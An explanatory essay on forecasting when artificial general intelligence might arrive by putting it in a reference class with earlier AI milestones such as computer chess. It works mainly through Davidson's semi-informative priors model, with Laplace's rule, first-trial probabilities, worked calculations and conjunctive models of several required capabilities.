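# Does artificial general intelligence belong in the same reference class as narrow AI milestones?

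## What does it mean to put AGI in a reference class?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but forecasters can estimate the date by extrapolating from current systems, listing the problems researchers still have to solve, or looking at past goals in AI. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have set themselves many milestones, or goals with a recognisable point of success, such as beating the world chess champion, and they have reached a good number of them. If AGI is another goal of that sort, the time the earlier ones took is evidence about how long AGI will take. A forecaster who reasons this way has put AGI in a reference class, which is a group of past cases that the forecaster considers similar to the one being forecast.

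### The outside view

The best-known example of the method comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team a little below average. The team finished the book eight years later.

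Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the first kind of estimate the inside view. The team had looked at its own plan and extrapolated from its progress so far. But the early chapters were the easy ones, and plans don't allow for divorces, illnesses and trouble with ministries. Fox's answer gave them the outside view, in which a forecaster ignores the particulars, finds similar cases and sees how those turned out. That yields a baseline prediction, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case. Oddly, Fox had known the relevant history all along and still guessed about two years, like everyone else. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes this as a general habit of treating the current problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past.

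Kahneman attributes the accuracy of Fox's figures to luck. He argues for the outside view in general, provided the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. People have also come to use the term "outside view" more loosely. The EA Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* notes several related senses and a proposal to drop the phrase. The original sense, forecasting from a class of past cases, is the one that matters for predicting when AGI will arrive.

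### From chess to general intelligence

To apply the method to AI, a forecaster lists goals that the field set for itself and counts the years between stating each goal and reaching it. The forecaster uses those intervals to calculate a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred in the reference class.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how a general-purpose computer could choose its moves. The program would look ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, score the positions at the end of each line, and pick the move that led to the best score against the strongest reply. Shannon thought chess was a good place to start partly because the allowed moves and the final aim of checkmate were sharply defined. Perfect play was out of reach because he estimated that there were about 10<sup>120</sup>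 possible lines, and a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. He aimed instead for a skilful game, perhaps comparable to that of a good human player.

The interval ends on May 11, 1997, when Garry Kasparov lost a six-game rematch to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* gives that as the date a world champion first lost a match to a machine. Kasparov lost 47 years after Shannon's paper. If chess were the only item on the list, the base rate would be one success in 47 years of trying, or roughly 2% a year.

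Even in this simple case, a forecaster has to choose which year to count from. Shannon had already presented the paper at a convention in March 1949. More importantly, he aimed for a program that plays like a good human player, which is much easier than beating the world champion. The Deep Blue team did aim to beat the champion, according to IBM's company history, *Deep Blue*. IBM hired two of the machine's builders in 1989, though both had begun the work before then. Counting from 1989 gives eight years to the 1997 win instead of 47, which makes the base rate for the same event about six times as high.

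The goals that nobody has reached belong on the list too. Leaving them out would be like Fox mentioning only the teams that finished. Many goals are also harder to date than chess. Shannon's paper lists other machines that he thought possible in the immediate future, including ones that translate languages, make logical deductions and orchestrate a melody. Orchestration has no clear result, like checkmate, to show when a machine has succeeded.

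General intelligence is as old a goal as most of these, which is why forecasters are tempted to compare them. In August 1955, five years after his chess paper, Shannon and three other researchers asked for money to hold a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The researchers wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected only to make a significant advance on one or more of these problems that summer, but general intelligence was a goal from the founding of the field. Researchers have since achieved the goal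 in chess, so it is natural to see general intelligence as a similar goal that is taking longer.

The proposal contained no test for having succeeded, and people still dispute whether AGI has a finish line at all. Forecasters need at least a working definition. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as a computer program or programs that can match any person at practically every kind of mental work, without costing more than the person would. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov would have been a milestone however much the machine cost, but a system that could do all of a lawyer's work at a hundred times the lawyer's fee would not meet Davidson's standard for that work.

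Davidson notes in a footnote that his definition covers both a single artificial agent that can do all the tasks and a collection of narrower systems that can do them together. A chess program, a translator, a legal researcher and several thousand other systems could therefore in principle collectively count as AGI, provided that between them they could do virtually all the tasks.

### The reference class problem

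All of this assumes that "goals of AI research" is the right group for AGI, but any case belongs to many groups. Kahneman's project was a curriculum written from scratch, a book by a committee, a job for a government ministry and a sideline for busy academics. Fox happened to know the record of only the first group, and the others might have given quite different figures. This is the reference class problem. The base rate depends on the class, and we can't use the data within each class to choose between them.

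AGI could be put in several reference classes, and their base rates differ widely. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his longer report, uses four: ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, technological developments that transformed work and society, other ambitious technologies now in progress, and notable mathematical conjectures. Davidson counts two good candidates for transformative developments in the last 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. That is a rate of one in 5,000 per year, before any allowance for the faster pace of modern technology. By comparison, a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research, and chess had one success in 47 years. Davidson's reviewers suggested further classes, such as hard business problems and very old ambitions like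 immortality or turning lead into gold.

The more closely a reference class fits AGI, the fewer cases it contains. The class that fits perfectly has AGI as its only member, so it has no past cases to count. Wider classes have plenty of past cases, but many of them resemble AGI only loosely. Davidson therefore uses several classes, weights each by how relevant it seems, and admits that the weights are highly subjective.

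The reference class problem is easiest to see for people who equate probability with frequency, since they must say which class they are measuring the frequency in. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that people who hold other accounts of probability, including those based on degrees of belief, face versions of the same problem as soon as their accounts give any real guidance about what to believe. He thinks treating every probability as conditional solves part of the problem. For example, the probability that AGI arrives within 50 years given that it is a goal of AI research can differ from the probability given that it is a transformative technology, without any contradiction. But we still have to decide which probability to act on. This applies directly to Davidson, whose probabilities are degrees of belief and whose report Hájek helped review.

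*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small across a large number of forecasts but cannot solve it for an individual one. A bank that scores thousands of borrowers, for example, eventually finds out which of its groupings predicted well. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters can't test their choice of reference class against many outcomes in the same way.

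### Arrival distributions

Whatever class a forecaster chooses, the result should be an arrival distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible date, rather than a single year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is exactly as likely as not to have arrived. A median of 2041 is therefore compatible with a good chance of 2030 and a good chance of 2080. A distribution can also include some probability of "never", like Fox's 40 percent for textbooks, and if that probability exceeds half, there is no median.

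People often want to know instead the chance that AGI arrives next year, given that it has not arrived so far. This equals the distribution's probability for next year divided by its total probability for next year, all later years and "never". The calculation leaves out past years because AGI did not arrive in them.

This conditional chance can rise, stay the same or fall as years pass without AGI. Three hypothetical forecasters in 1956 each give AGI a 1% chance of arriving in 1957. The first is certain that AGI will arrive within a century and spreads the probability evenly, at 1% per year. The second thinks that AGI has a known 1% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. The third does not know the yearly chance, starts with a best guess of 1%, and lowers the guess after each year without AGI. In this example, AGI has still not arrived at the end of 2026, after 70 years.

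| Forecaster in 1956 | Median in 1956 | Chance in 2027, given no AGI by then | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 100 years | 2006 | 3.3% | 2041 |
| Known chance of 1% a year | 2025 | 1% | 2095 |
| Unknown chance, first guess 1% | 2055 | 0.6% | 2195 |

After the same 70 years of failure to build AGI, the first forecaster thinks it is more imminent, the second leaves its yearly chance unchanged, and the third thinks it is more distant. Davidson accepts equal shares of probability only when the forecaster has grounds for an end-point, a date by which AGI will almost certainly exist, and he mostly doesn't use one for AGI.

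His own method works like the third forecaster's. He illustrates it with a traveller in an unfamiliar country who has seen ten dry days in a row. If the traveller began by thinking rain was as likely as not on any given day, the chance of rain tomorrow is now 1 in 12. If the traveller began by thinking the chance was 1 in 50, it is now 1 in 60. The same ten dry days change the estimate less for someone who already expected little rain. Similarly, the failure to build AGI so far should change the estimate less for someone who always thought it would be hard. The reference class is supposed to show how hard it was reasonable in 1956 to expect AGI to be.

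### Three views of the comparison

On one view, AGI is the same kind of goal as champion-level chess, though much larger, and a research field will reach it as fields reach other goals, through decades of work. If so, the record of earlier goals is direct evidence about when AGI will arrive, and the remaining disputes are over which goals to list and how to count the years.

Others see AGI as a set of capabilities, all of which must be present. Each may closely resemble a past milestone. But AGI arrives only with the last of them, so the typical time to reach a milestone is of limited use, and the forecaster has to estimate how long the slowest capability will take.

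Others deny that AGI resembles narrow milestones such as chess. Chess is a bounded task, whose inputs, rules and test of success were fixed before anybody wrote a program to play it. These people take the defining feature of AGI to be open-ended generality, the ability to learn and perform tasks that nobody specified in advance, and they hold that no record of success at bounded tasks provides a base rate for it. Even Davidson, who bases his forecast on reference classes, concedes that the development of AGI has no clear historical analogies.

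## When would AGI arrive if it were one more goal of the field?

Davidson asks what a forecaster should believe after going into isolation in 1956 and receiving one short update a year since then. The updates cover how much effort went into AI research and whether AGI exists yet, but not what the researchers achieved. Without knowing about results such as Deep Blue, the forecaster can't judge how close AGI is, and has only a sense of how long ambitious goals usually take and a count of the years that have passed. If AGI is one more goal of the field, that should be enough to give a rough probability for each date.

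### The update rule

Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, with the same unknown chance of success every year. He needs a rule for how much each failure should lower the forecaster's estimate of that chance.

The classic rule comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of *N* days so far. His answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observations. For AGI, 64 years of failure up to the end of 2020 would give a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

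Davidson thinks these figures are much too high because the forecaster starts out far too optimistic. Before the first trial there are only the two imaginary observations, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI at one half in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and the forecaster will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

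He solves this by keeping the one imaginary success, which he calls a virtual success, and adding many more imaginary failures. If there are *g* imaginary observations in all, the chance of success in the first year of effort, called the first-trial probability, is 1/*g*. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(*g* + *n*). With *g* = 300, the annual chance starts at 1/300 and falls to 1/370 after 70 years of failure.

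To find the chance of AGI within the next *k* years, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failing in each of them. These are (*g* + *n* − 1)/(*g* + *n*) for the first year, (*g* + *n*)/(*g* + *n* + 1) for the next, and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*g* − 1 + *n*)/(*g* − 1 + *n* + *k*) as the chance of failing every time. The chance of success is what remains:

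*k* / (*g* − 1 + *n* + *k*)

Davidson's central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300. With *n* = 64 and *k* = 16, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability.

Before any failures, the chance of success reaches one half when *k* = *g* − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore implies that, as of 1956, AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

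The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the forecaster lowers the probability after failures. Fifty failures lower a starting guess of 1/100 to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and to 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds 1/600 too low, because fifty failures would not greatly surprise someone who expected a 1% chance of success each year. He finds the drop to 1/105 too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and at a first-trial probability of 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 4.2% only to 3.6%.

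The starting date makes little difference either. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the figure from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 3.1% when Davidson weights each year by the pace of technological progress, which was far slower in the ancient world. With that weighting, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as 139 trials. If every year counted equally, the figure would be 0.22%.

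### Six more years without AGI

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the count of failures will be 70, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036. The same formula then gives lower chances and later medians.

| First-trial probability | Median in 1956 | Chance by 2036, from end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, from end of 2026 | Median at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 2005 | 12% | 7.8% | 2145 |
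| 1/100 | 2055 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 2955 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3095 |

For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the six years without AGI lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 16/379 to 10/379. The denominator stays the same because 2036 is still 80 years after 1956. Each failed year also pushes the median arrival date back by two years, one for the year that has passed and one because the forecaster now thinks AGI is harder.

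AI systems improved enormously over those six years, but the forecaster in isolation doesn't know that, so six years of stagnation would have lowered the figures by the same amount. Davidson leaves progress out because he wants a starting point that people can adjust using what they know about real systems. In 2021 he thought this adjustment should lower the probability for the next few years, since the best systems were still far from AGI. A forecaster in 2026 has to make that adjustment again with very different systems.

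The 70 failures limit how optimistic the forecaster can be. Even Laplace's first-trial probability of one half gives only a 10/81, or 12%, chance of AGI in the next ten years. But the failures don't justify extreme pessimism. To put that chance below 1%, the forecaster must have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries. Davidson makes this point against people who argue that AGI must be far away because researchers have been trying for so long.

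### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson uses four reference classes to get his first-trial probability. He relies mainly on the one he considers most informative, ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a number of decades.

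His examples are in a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. He reports 11, with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78. The supplement has ten entries, but the one on DNA has two possible end dates, and counting it twice reproduces both figures.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nuclear force unknown, 1930 | Atom bomb, 1945 | 15 |
| Components of DNA unidentified, 1927 | DNA's relationship to RNA and proteins understood, 1957 | 30 |
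| Infections mostly treated with folk remedies, 1900 | Most of today's antibiotic classes on the market, 1962 | 62 |
| No controlled powered flight, 1900 | Moon landing and jumbo jet, 1969 | 69 |
| First general-purpose digital computer, 1945 | Over 3 billion internet users, 2015 | 70 |
| Electron unknown, 1895 | Standard model of particle physics, 1970 | 75 |
| Start of electrification in the US and Britain, 1880 | End of electrification, 1960 | 80 |
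| Lavoisier's definition of an element, 1789 | Mendeleev's periodic table, 1871 | 82 |
| Components of DNA unidentified, 1927 | Rapid DNA sequencing and editing, 2020 | 93 |
| First solar panel, 1881 | Solar supplies 2.6% of world electricity, 2017 | 136 |
| First commercial steam engine, 1712 | Steam supplies 80% of US power, 1860 | 148 |

Davidson says a naive reading of this record would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. He goes lower for AGI because it may be more ambitious than anything in the table. AGI might also consist of thousands of specialised systems, in which case the field would have to work through all human tasks and might need many separate breakthroughs. He also suspects that fields succeed less often at goals they announce in advance than at exploring a new area freely. He then divides by three because he listed only successes. The result is 1/300,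 which gives a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort.

He is more confident that the number should not be tiny. At 1/3000, a serious field would have only about a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims after 100 years of sustained work, and he considers anything lower overconfident.

These examples are weak evidence about how long it takes to reach a goal, because most of the intervals don't begin with anyone setting one. Nobody in 1895 was trying to write down the standard model, which describes particles that physicists had not yet discovered. The steam, solar and computing intervals begin with a working machine and measure how long it took to spread. The first AGI would be the equivalent of the first steam engine, so these three intervals begin with the kind of event Davidson wants to date. Some of the end dates are also arbitrary. The solar interval, for example,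 could have ended when solar power reached 1% of electricity or when it reached 2.6%.

Davidson calls the list an intuition pump and says he would ideally have gathered data on how often scientific fields achieve their ambitious goals. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. Dividing or multiplying 1/300 by three gives a probability of AGI in the next ten years of 1.0% to 5.6%.

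### How 4% becomes 8%

Davidson's overall estimate is 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. It is higher than 4.2% mainly because he doesn't think a calendar year is always the right unit of effort. A fast-growing field may get more done in a year than a typical field. So he also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system.

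The researcher-year version is easy to check roughly. The number of researchers in the US grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the field of AI has grown by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers. So if a typical field gets one trial a year, AI gets about two and a half. The 64 years of failure then count as 160 trials and the 16 years to 2036 as 40, which makes the chance of success by 2036 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. Davidson's fuller calculation gives the same figure.

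Computing power was growing even faster, so trials based on it give 15%. That figure depends on forecasts of future spending. The most expensive training run in 2020 cost about $4.6 million, and Davidson considers figures from $100 million to $100 billion for 2036. He then combines the three kinds of trial, allows a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and gets 8% for 2036 and only 20% for 2100.

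Davidson also calculated that the 8% drops to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. Assuming no system built by then met his definition, 4.6% is the figure to quote now, although it still relies on his 2021 forecasts of growth in researchers and computing power.

### The same median with a different spread

Two reference classes with the same median can give very different forecasts. This matters because people often summarise a class by its median, as in "goals like this take about 50 years". In a made-up example, half the goals in a class are reached within 50 years, and one is still unmet after 70. The chance of reaching that goal in the next ten years depends on how widely the completion times are spread.

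| Distribution of times | Middle 80% of goals take | Still unmet after 70 years | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's long-tailed form | 6 to 450 years | 42% | 7.7% |
| Exponential | 8 to 166 years | 38% | 12.9% |
| Lognormal, sigma 0.4 | 30 to 83 years | 20% | 40% |

An exponential distribution has the same known chance of success every year, here about 1.4%. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve whose width is measured by sigma. With a sigma of 0.4, most goals take roughly similar times, so one that is still unmet after 70 years is overdue and will probably be reached soon. Under Davidson's form, such a goal is probably one of the hard ones and could easily take centuries more.

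A narrow spread can also make the goal look much more distant. If the median were 299 years, as in Davidson's central case, a lognormal with a sigma of 0.4 would give only about a 0.03% chance of reaching the goal in the next ten years, compared with 2.6% under his rule. A forecaster who uses a narrow distribution therefore needs to be fairly sure of the median.

Davidson doubts that any other reasonable distribution would change his answer by more than a factor of two. For instance, replacing the unknown yearly chance with a known one raises his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.2%, or from 8.9% to 15% if the first-trial probability is 1/100. But he considers only distributions that express deep uncertainty about how hard AGI is. He says his rule would not suit a project with many close precedents that all took a similar time.

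The more closely AGI resembles the earlier goals, the less reason there is to use a tail as long as Davidson's. His 11 intervals are less spread out than his rule implies. A lognormal with their spread has a sigma of about 0.65. With a median of 75 years, it gives a goal still unmet after 70 years a 15% chance of success in the next ten. His rule with the same median gives 6.5%. Neither number is a good forecast for AGI, because the dates are so doubtful, but replacing the spread of the earlier goals with Davidson's longer tail cuts the chance by more than half.

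### Would chess get the same forecast?

Davidson raises the objection that his method might make similar predictions for "chess grandmaster AI" and for AGI, which would be a serious flaw. AGI could almost certainly play chess like a grandmaster, so it should not arrive before grandmaster-level chess AI. If both goals had the same probability of being reached by every date, a forecaster would have to be certain that they would arrive together. A forecaster in 1956 would have had to rule out a chess machine like Deep Blue in a world without AGI.

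He replies that a forecaster can choose different inputs for chess, such as a higher first-trial probability or a different initial chance that the goal is impossible. The reference classes change too, since a chess program doesn't belong among technologies that transform society. He concedes that these choices are highly subjective and may not change when the goal changes slightly.

Applying the rule to chess shows how much the result depends on the first-trial probability. Starting in 1956, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 12% chance of success by 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 46%. To choose 1/50, a forecaster in 1956 would have needed to know that chess was much easier than general intelligence. Shannon had good reasons to expect chess to be tractable, but those reasons came from studying the game. Davidson's reply therefore works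 only if the forecaster already has some idea of how hard each goal is, and Davidson's reference class provides little information about that.

A comment on the EA Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* notes that the method should also work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. Davidson says that for far-fetched events, such as finding the philosopher's stone, he would use a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start and a higher chance of impossibility. These adjustments are sensible, but it is hard to know whether people without hindsight would make them well. As a test for future work, Davidson suggests collecting technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and seeing how the method would have done.

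### What counts as a first trial?

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the method "useless" because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. AI researchers in 1956 weren't making a separate attempt at AGI each year, so it is strange to ask how likely the first attempt was to succeed.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the first ten years depends on the length of a trial. It is 99% if a trial lasts a month, 91% if it lasts a year and 83% if it lasts two years. Davidson avoids this by choosing the first-trial probability to match an estimated chance of success over a longer period. Suppose a forecaster thinks there was a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years. That requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 with yearly trials and 1/2161 with monthly trials. After 70 years of failure,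 the chance of success in the next ten years is 3.8% in both cases (10/260 with yearly trials and 120/3120 with monthly trials).

So the forecaster can derive the first-trial probability from a view about the first few decades, or the first century, of AI research, without a separate opinion about the first year. The longer-term view may be badly founded, but it is about something meaningful.

The reader's objection is stronger against the assumption that every year has the same chance of success. Under the rule, 1957 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, although researchers had barely started. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic. He suggests starting the count later, for example in 1966 if the first ten years were hopeless. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 only from 2.6% to 2.7%. The starting date matters more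 if the first-trial probability is more optimistic. At 1/50, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance from 7.8% to 12%. Davidson also suggests treating AGI as several separate achievements that must all be in place, which makes success in the early years very unlikely.

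## What changes if the last of several capabilities sets the date?

Davidson uses an example to explain why a single goal can need several forecasts. Suppose the goal is that, by 2036, physicists will have a unified theory, a person will have stood on Mars and builders will have finished a tower more than a kilometre tall. A sensible forecaster would estimate the three chances separately and multiply them, because the projects are largely unrelated and all must succeed.

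If AGI is likewise a set of capabilities that must all be present, the forecaster has to combine the separate distributions of their arrival dates. Such a forecast is a conjunctive model, and the capabilities are its components.

### Four ways to divide AGI

Davidson gives four definitions of AGI that are lists of components. One is a list of jobs, so that AGI exists once AI has automated driving, teaching, consulting and so on. Another requires human-level ability in the subfields of AI research, such as vision, language processing, planning and social skills. A third lists prerequisites, such as good exploration, good memory, hierarchical planning (breaking a large aim into smaller ones) and learning from few examples. A fourth requires human ability in virtually all cognitive domains. He adds that the components could be research breakthroughs instead of capabilities.

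These lists describe the same AGI, but a list of jobs could have thousands of entries, while a list of prerequisites might have five. A better way of learning from few examples would probably help with driving, teaching and consulting, so thousands of jobs might depend on a handful of prerequisites. A forecaster who treats every job as a separate project will therefore get a very different date from one who counts prerequisites.

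Davidson doesn't try to identify the components, and his model doesn't require it. Each component is the goal of its own line of research, and none has to be a step toward another. He argues that treating AGI as a single goal is accurate only if all the components are highly correlated, and that a conjunctive model fits better if even two of them are independent. He concludes that forecasters should give some weight to AGI being a conjunction of a fairly small number of independent components. This is much weaker than claiming that every job is a separate problem.

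### The product rule

Two components are independent if learning when one arrives would not change the forecast for the other. If each has a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years, the chance that both do is 25%. With three such components the chance falls to 12.5%, and with ten it is about 0.1%.

In general, if *F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) is the chance that the first component has arrived by date *t*, *F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) the chance for the second, and so on up to *m* components, the chance that AGI has arrived by date *t* is

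*F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) × *F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) × … × *F*<sub>*m*</sub>(*t*)

The median date for AGI is the date at which this product reaches one half. If each component's arrival time follows an exponential distribution with a median of 50 years, the chance that it is still missing halves every 50 years. With ten components, each must have a 93.3% chance of having arrived, since 0.933^10 is about one half, which leaves a 6.7% chance that it is missing. Reaching 6.7% takes about 3.9 halvings, or 195 years.

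The result depends heavily on how widely the waiting times are spread. The next table gives the median wait in years for the last component when each component alone has a median wait of 50 years. It uses the same three distributions that gave very different forecasts for a single goal.

| Independent components | Lognormal, sigma 0.4 | Exponential | Long-tailed update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
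| 2 | 62 | 89 | 121 |
| 5 | 79 | 147 | 336 |
| 10 | 91 | 195 | 697 |
| 100 | 134 | 359 | 7,189 |

Under the exponential distribution, doubling a long list of components adds about 50 years, because about half of the missing components arrive in every 50-year period. Under Davidson's long-tailed rule, doubling the list roughly doubles the wait, because a long list will almost certainly include an extremely hard component, and AGI can't arrive before that component does. If the components all take fairly similar times, requiring a hundred of them instead of one raises the median only from 50 years to 134.

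Two forecasters could therefore agree that milestones typically take 50 years and that AGI has 100 components, but still differ by thousands of years on when AGI will arrive because they disagree about how long the slowest few components will take. The best evidence about these slow cases comes from the milestones that nobody has reached.

The word "virtually" in the definition of AGI also matters more than it seems to. If AGI needs only 95 of 100 exponential components, the median wait is about 210 years instead of 359, because the slowest five no longer delay it.

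### Why more components can make AGI look closer

Davidson gives each component its own copy of his update rule, which lowers the estimated yearly chance of success after every year of failure. All the components start in 1956 with the same first-trial probability, and he multiplies the resulting probabilities. This makes AGI more distant if each component is as hard as he took AGI to be. Two components with a first-trial probability of 1/300 each would cut the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, from 4.2% to 1.4%.

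But he thinks that would count the same difficulty twice. His 1/300 already allows for AGI needing many separate achievements, and the historical technologies he based it on probably needed many too. He therefore keeps the 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years that 1/300 implies, and sets each component's first-trial probability high enough to match it. That probability is about 1/100 with two components, 1/30 with five, 1/17 with ten, and 2/5 with a hundred, in which case a typical component takes less than two years.

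Under that constraint, more components slightly raise the chance of AGI by 2036. The 2020 figures below are Davidson's, and the last two columns apply his method to a forecaster who has seen six more years without AGI.

| Components | Chance by 2036, from end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, from end of 2026 | Median at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 3.4% | about 2280 |
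| 100 | 6.9% | 4.5% | about 2200 |

In the two-component case, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, a given component has a 39% chance (64/163) of arriving in the first 64 years and a 45% chance (80/179) of arriving in the first 80. Squaring these fractions gives a 15.4% chance of AGI by the end of 2020 and a 20.0% chance by the end of 2036. AGI had not arrived by 2020, so the forecaster divides the difference, 4.6 percentage points, by the 84.6% chance of that outcome to get 5.4%.

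The increase comes from moving probability out of the early years. In 1956, a forecaster who saw AGI as a single goal would have given it an 18% chance of arriving by 2020 and a 25% chance by 2056. If AGI needs 100 components, the chance by 2020 falls to 12%, because they are unlikely to all arrive so soon. The chance by 2056 must still be 25%, so more of the probability falls between 2020 and 2056.

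A conjunctive model, in which AGI arrives only once several capabilities have been achieved, makes the forecast more realistic because 1957 is no longer the most likely year for AGI. With two components, the chance of success in the first year drops from 1 in 300 to 1 in 10,000, and the yearly chance then rises for some decades before slowly falling. Davidson finds it intuitive that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* also notes that the conjunctive model relaxes Davidson's assumption of a constant chance of success in every trial. After 25 to 50 years, the conjunctive forecasts overtake the single-goal forecast, even with 1,000 components.

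Other starting points give a similar pattern. If the single goal has a first-trial probability of 1/50, going to 100 components raises the chance by 2036 from 12% to 15%. At 1/1000, the chance rises from 1.5% to 2.9%. Davidson concludes that a conjunctive model should multiply the chance by between one and two, which he calls a minor adjustment.

The conclusion depends on holding the 100-year figure fixed. Davidson notes that a forecaster who instead fixes the chance of AGI in the first 500 years can get a very low forecast. A single goal with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 has a 33% chance of success in 500 years. If a hundred components together have the same 33% chance of all arriving in that time, they have only a 0.5% chance of all arriving in the first century, and about a 0.1% chance of doing so between 2020 and 2036. This forecast assumes that AGI is so hard, and has so many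 independent parts, that a century of work is almost bound to fail. He thinks nobody can justify being confident of that, given how often serious fields achieve large goals in a century, though he gives it some weight.

Davidson's conjunctive model combines the first two views of AGI. Treating AGI as a conjunction changes the shape of the forecast but doesn't determine whether AGI is far away. That also depends on how likely the whole conjunction was to succeed over some long period, and Davidson takes that number from the same reference class as before, based on the view that AGI is one more goal.

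### When several components still remain

The forecasts so far assume only that at least one component is missing. If the forecaster knows that several are missing, AGI in the near future becomes much less likely. Davidson illustrates this with Laplace's rule. After 64 years of failure, each missing component has a 16/81 chance of arriving in the next 16 years. He squares that number for two components, cubes it for three, and so on. The third column below applies the same method at the end of 2026, after 70 years of failure.

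| Components still missing | All arrive by 2036, from end of 2020 | All arrive by 2036, from end of 2026 | All arrive by 2120, from end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.003% | 8% |

If AGI still needs three components, its chance of arriving by 2036 is below 1%, even with an extremely optimistic starting point. Each component has a 20% chance of arriving by then, so the chance of all three is 0.8%. By 2120, after 100 years, each has a 61% chance, and the chance of all three is about 23%. Believing that several hard problems remain is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in the next decade, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will arrive in the next century.

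Having 100 components raises the forecast while having three lowers it sharply because the 100 are all the components AGI needs and the three are only those still missing. In the version with 100 components, each is easy, so nearly all of them have probably arrived after 64 years. The forecaster knows only that at least one is missing. Given that, there is a 29% chance that one component is missing, a 31% chance that two are, a 22% chance that three are, and an 18% chance that more than three are.

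If only one component is missing, AGI has about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. That possibility contributes nearly six of the 6.9 percentage points in the earlier table. If two are missing, the chance is about 4%, and with three it is about 0.8%. When the number of missing components is unknown, the forecast is an average of forecasts like those in the table above, weighted by how likely each number is. Learning the number would replace that average with the forecast for that number.

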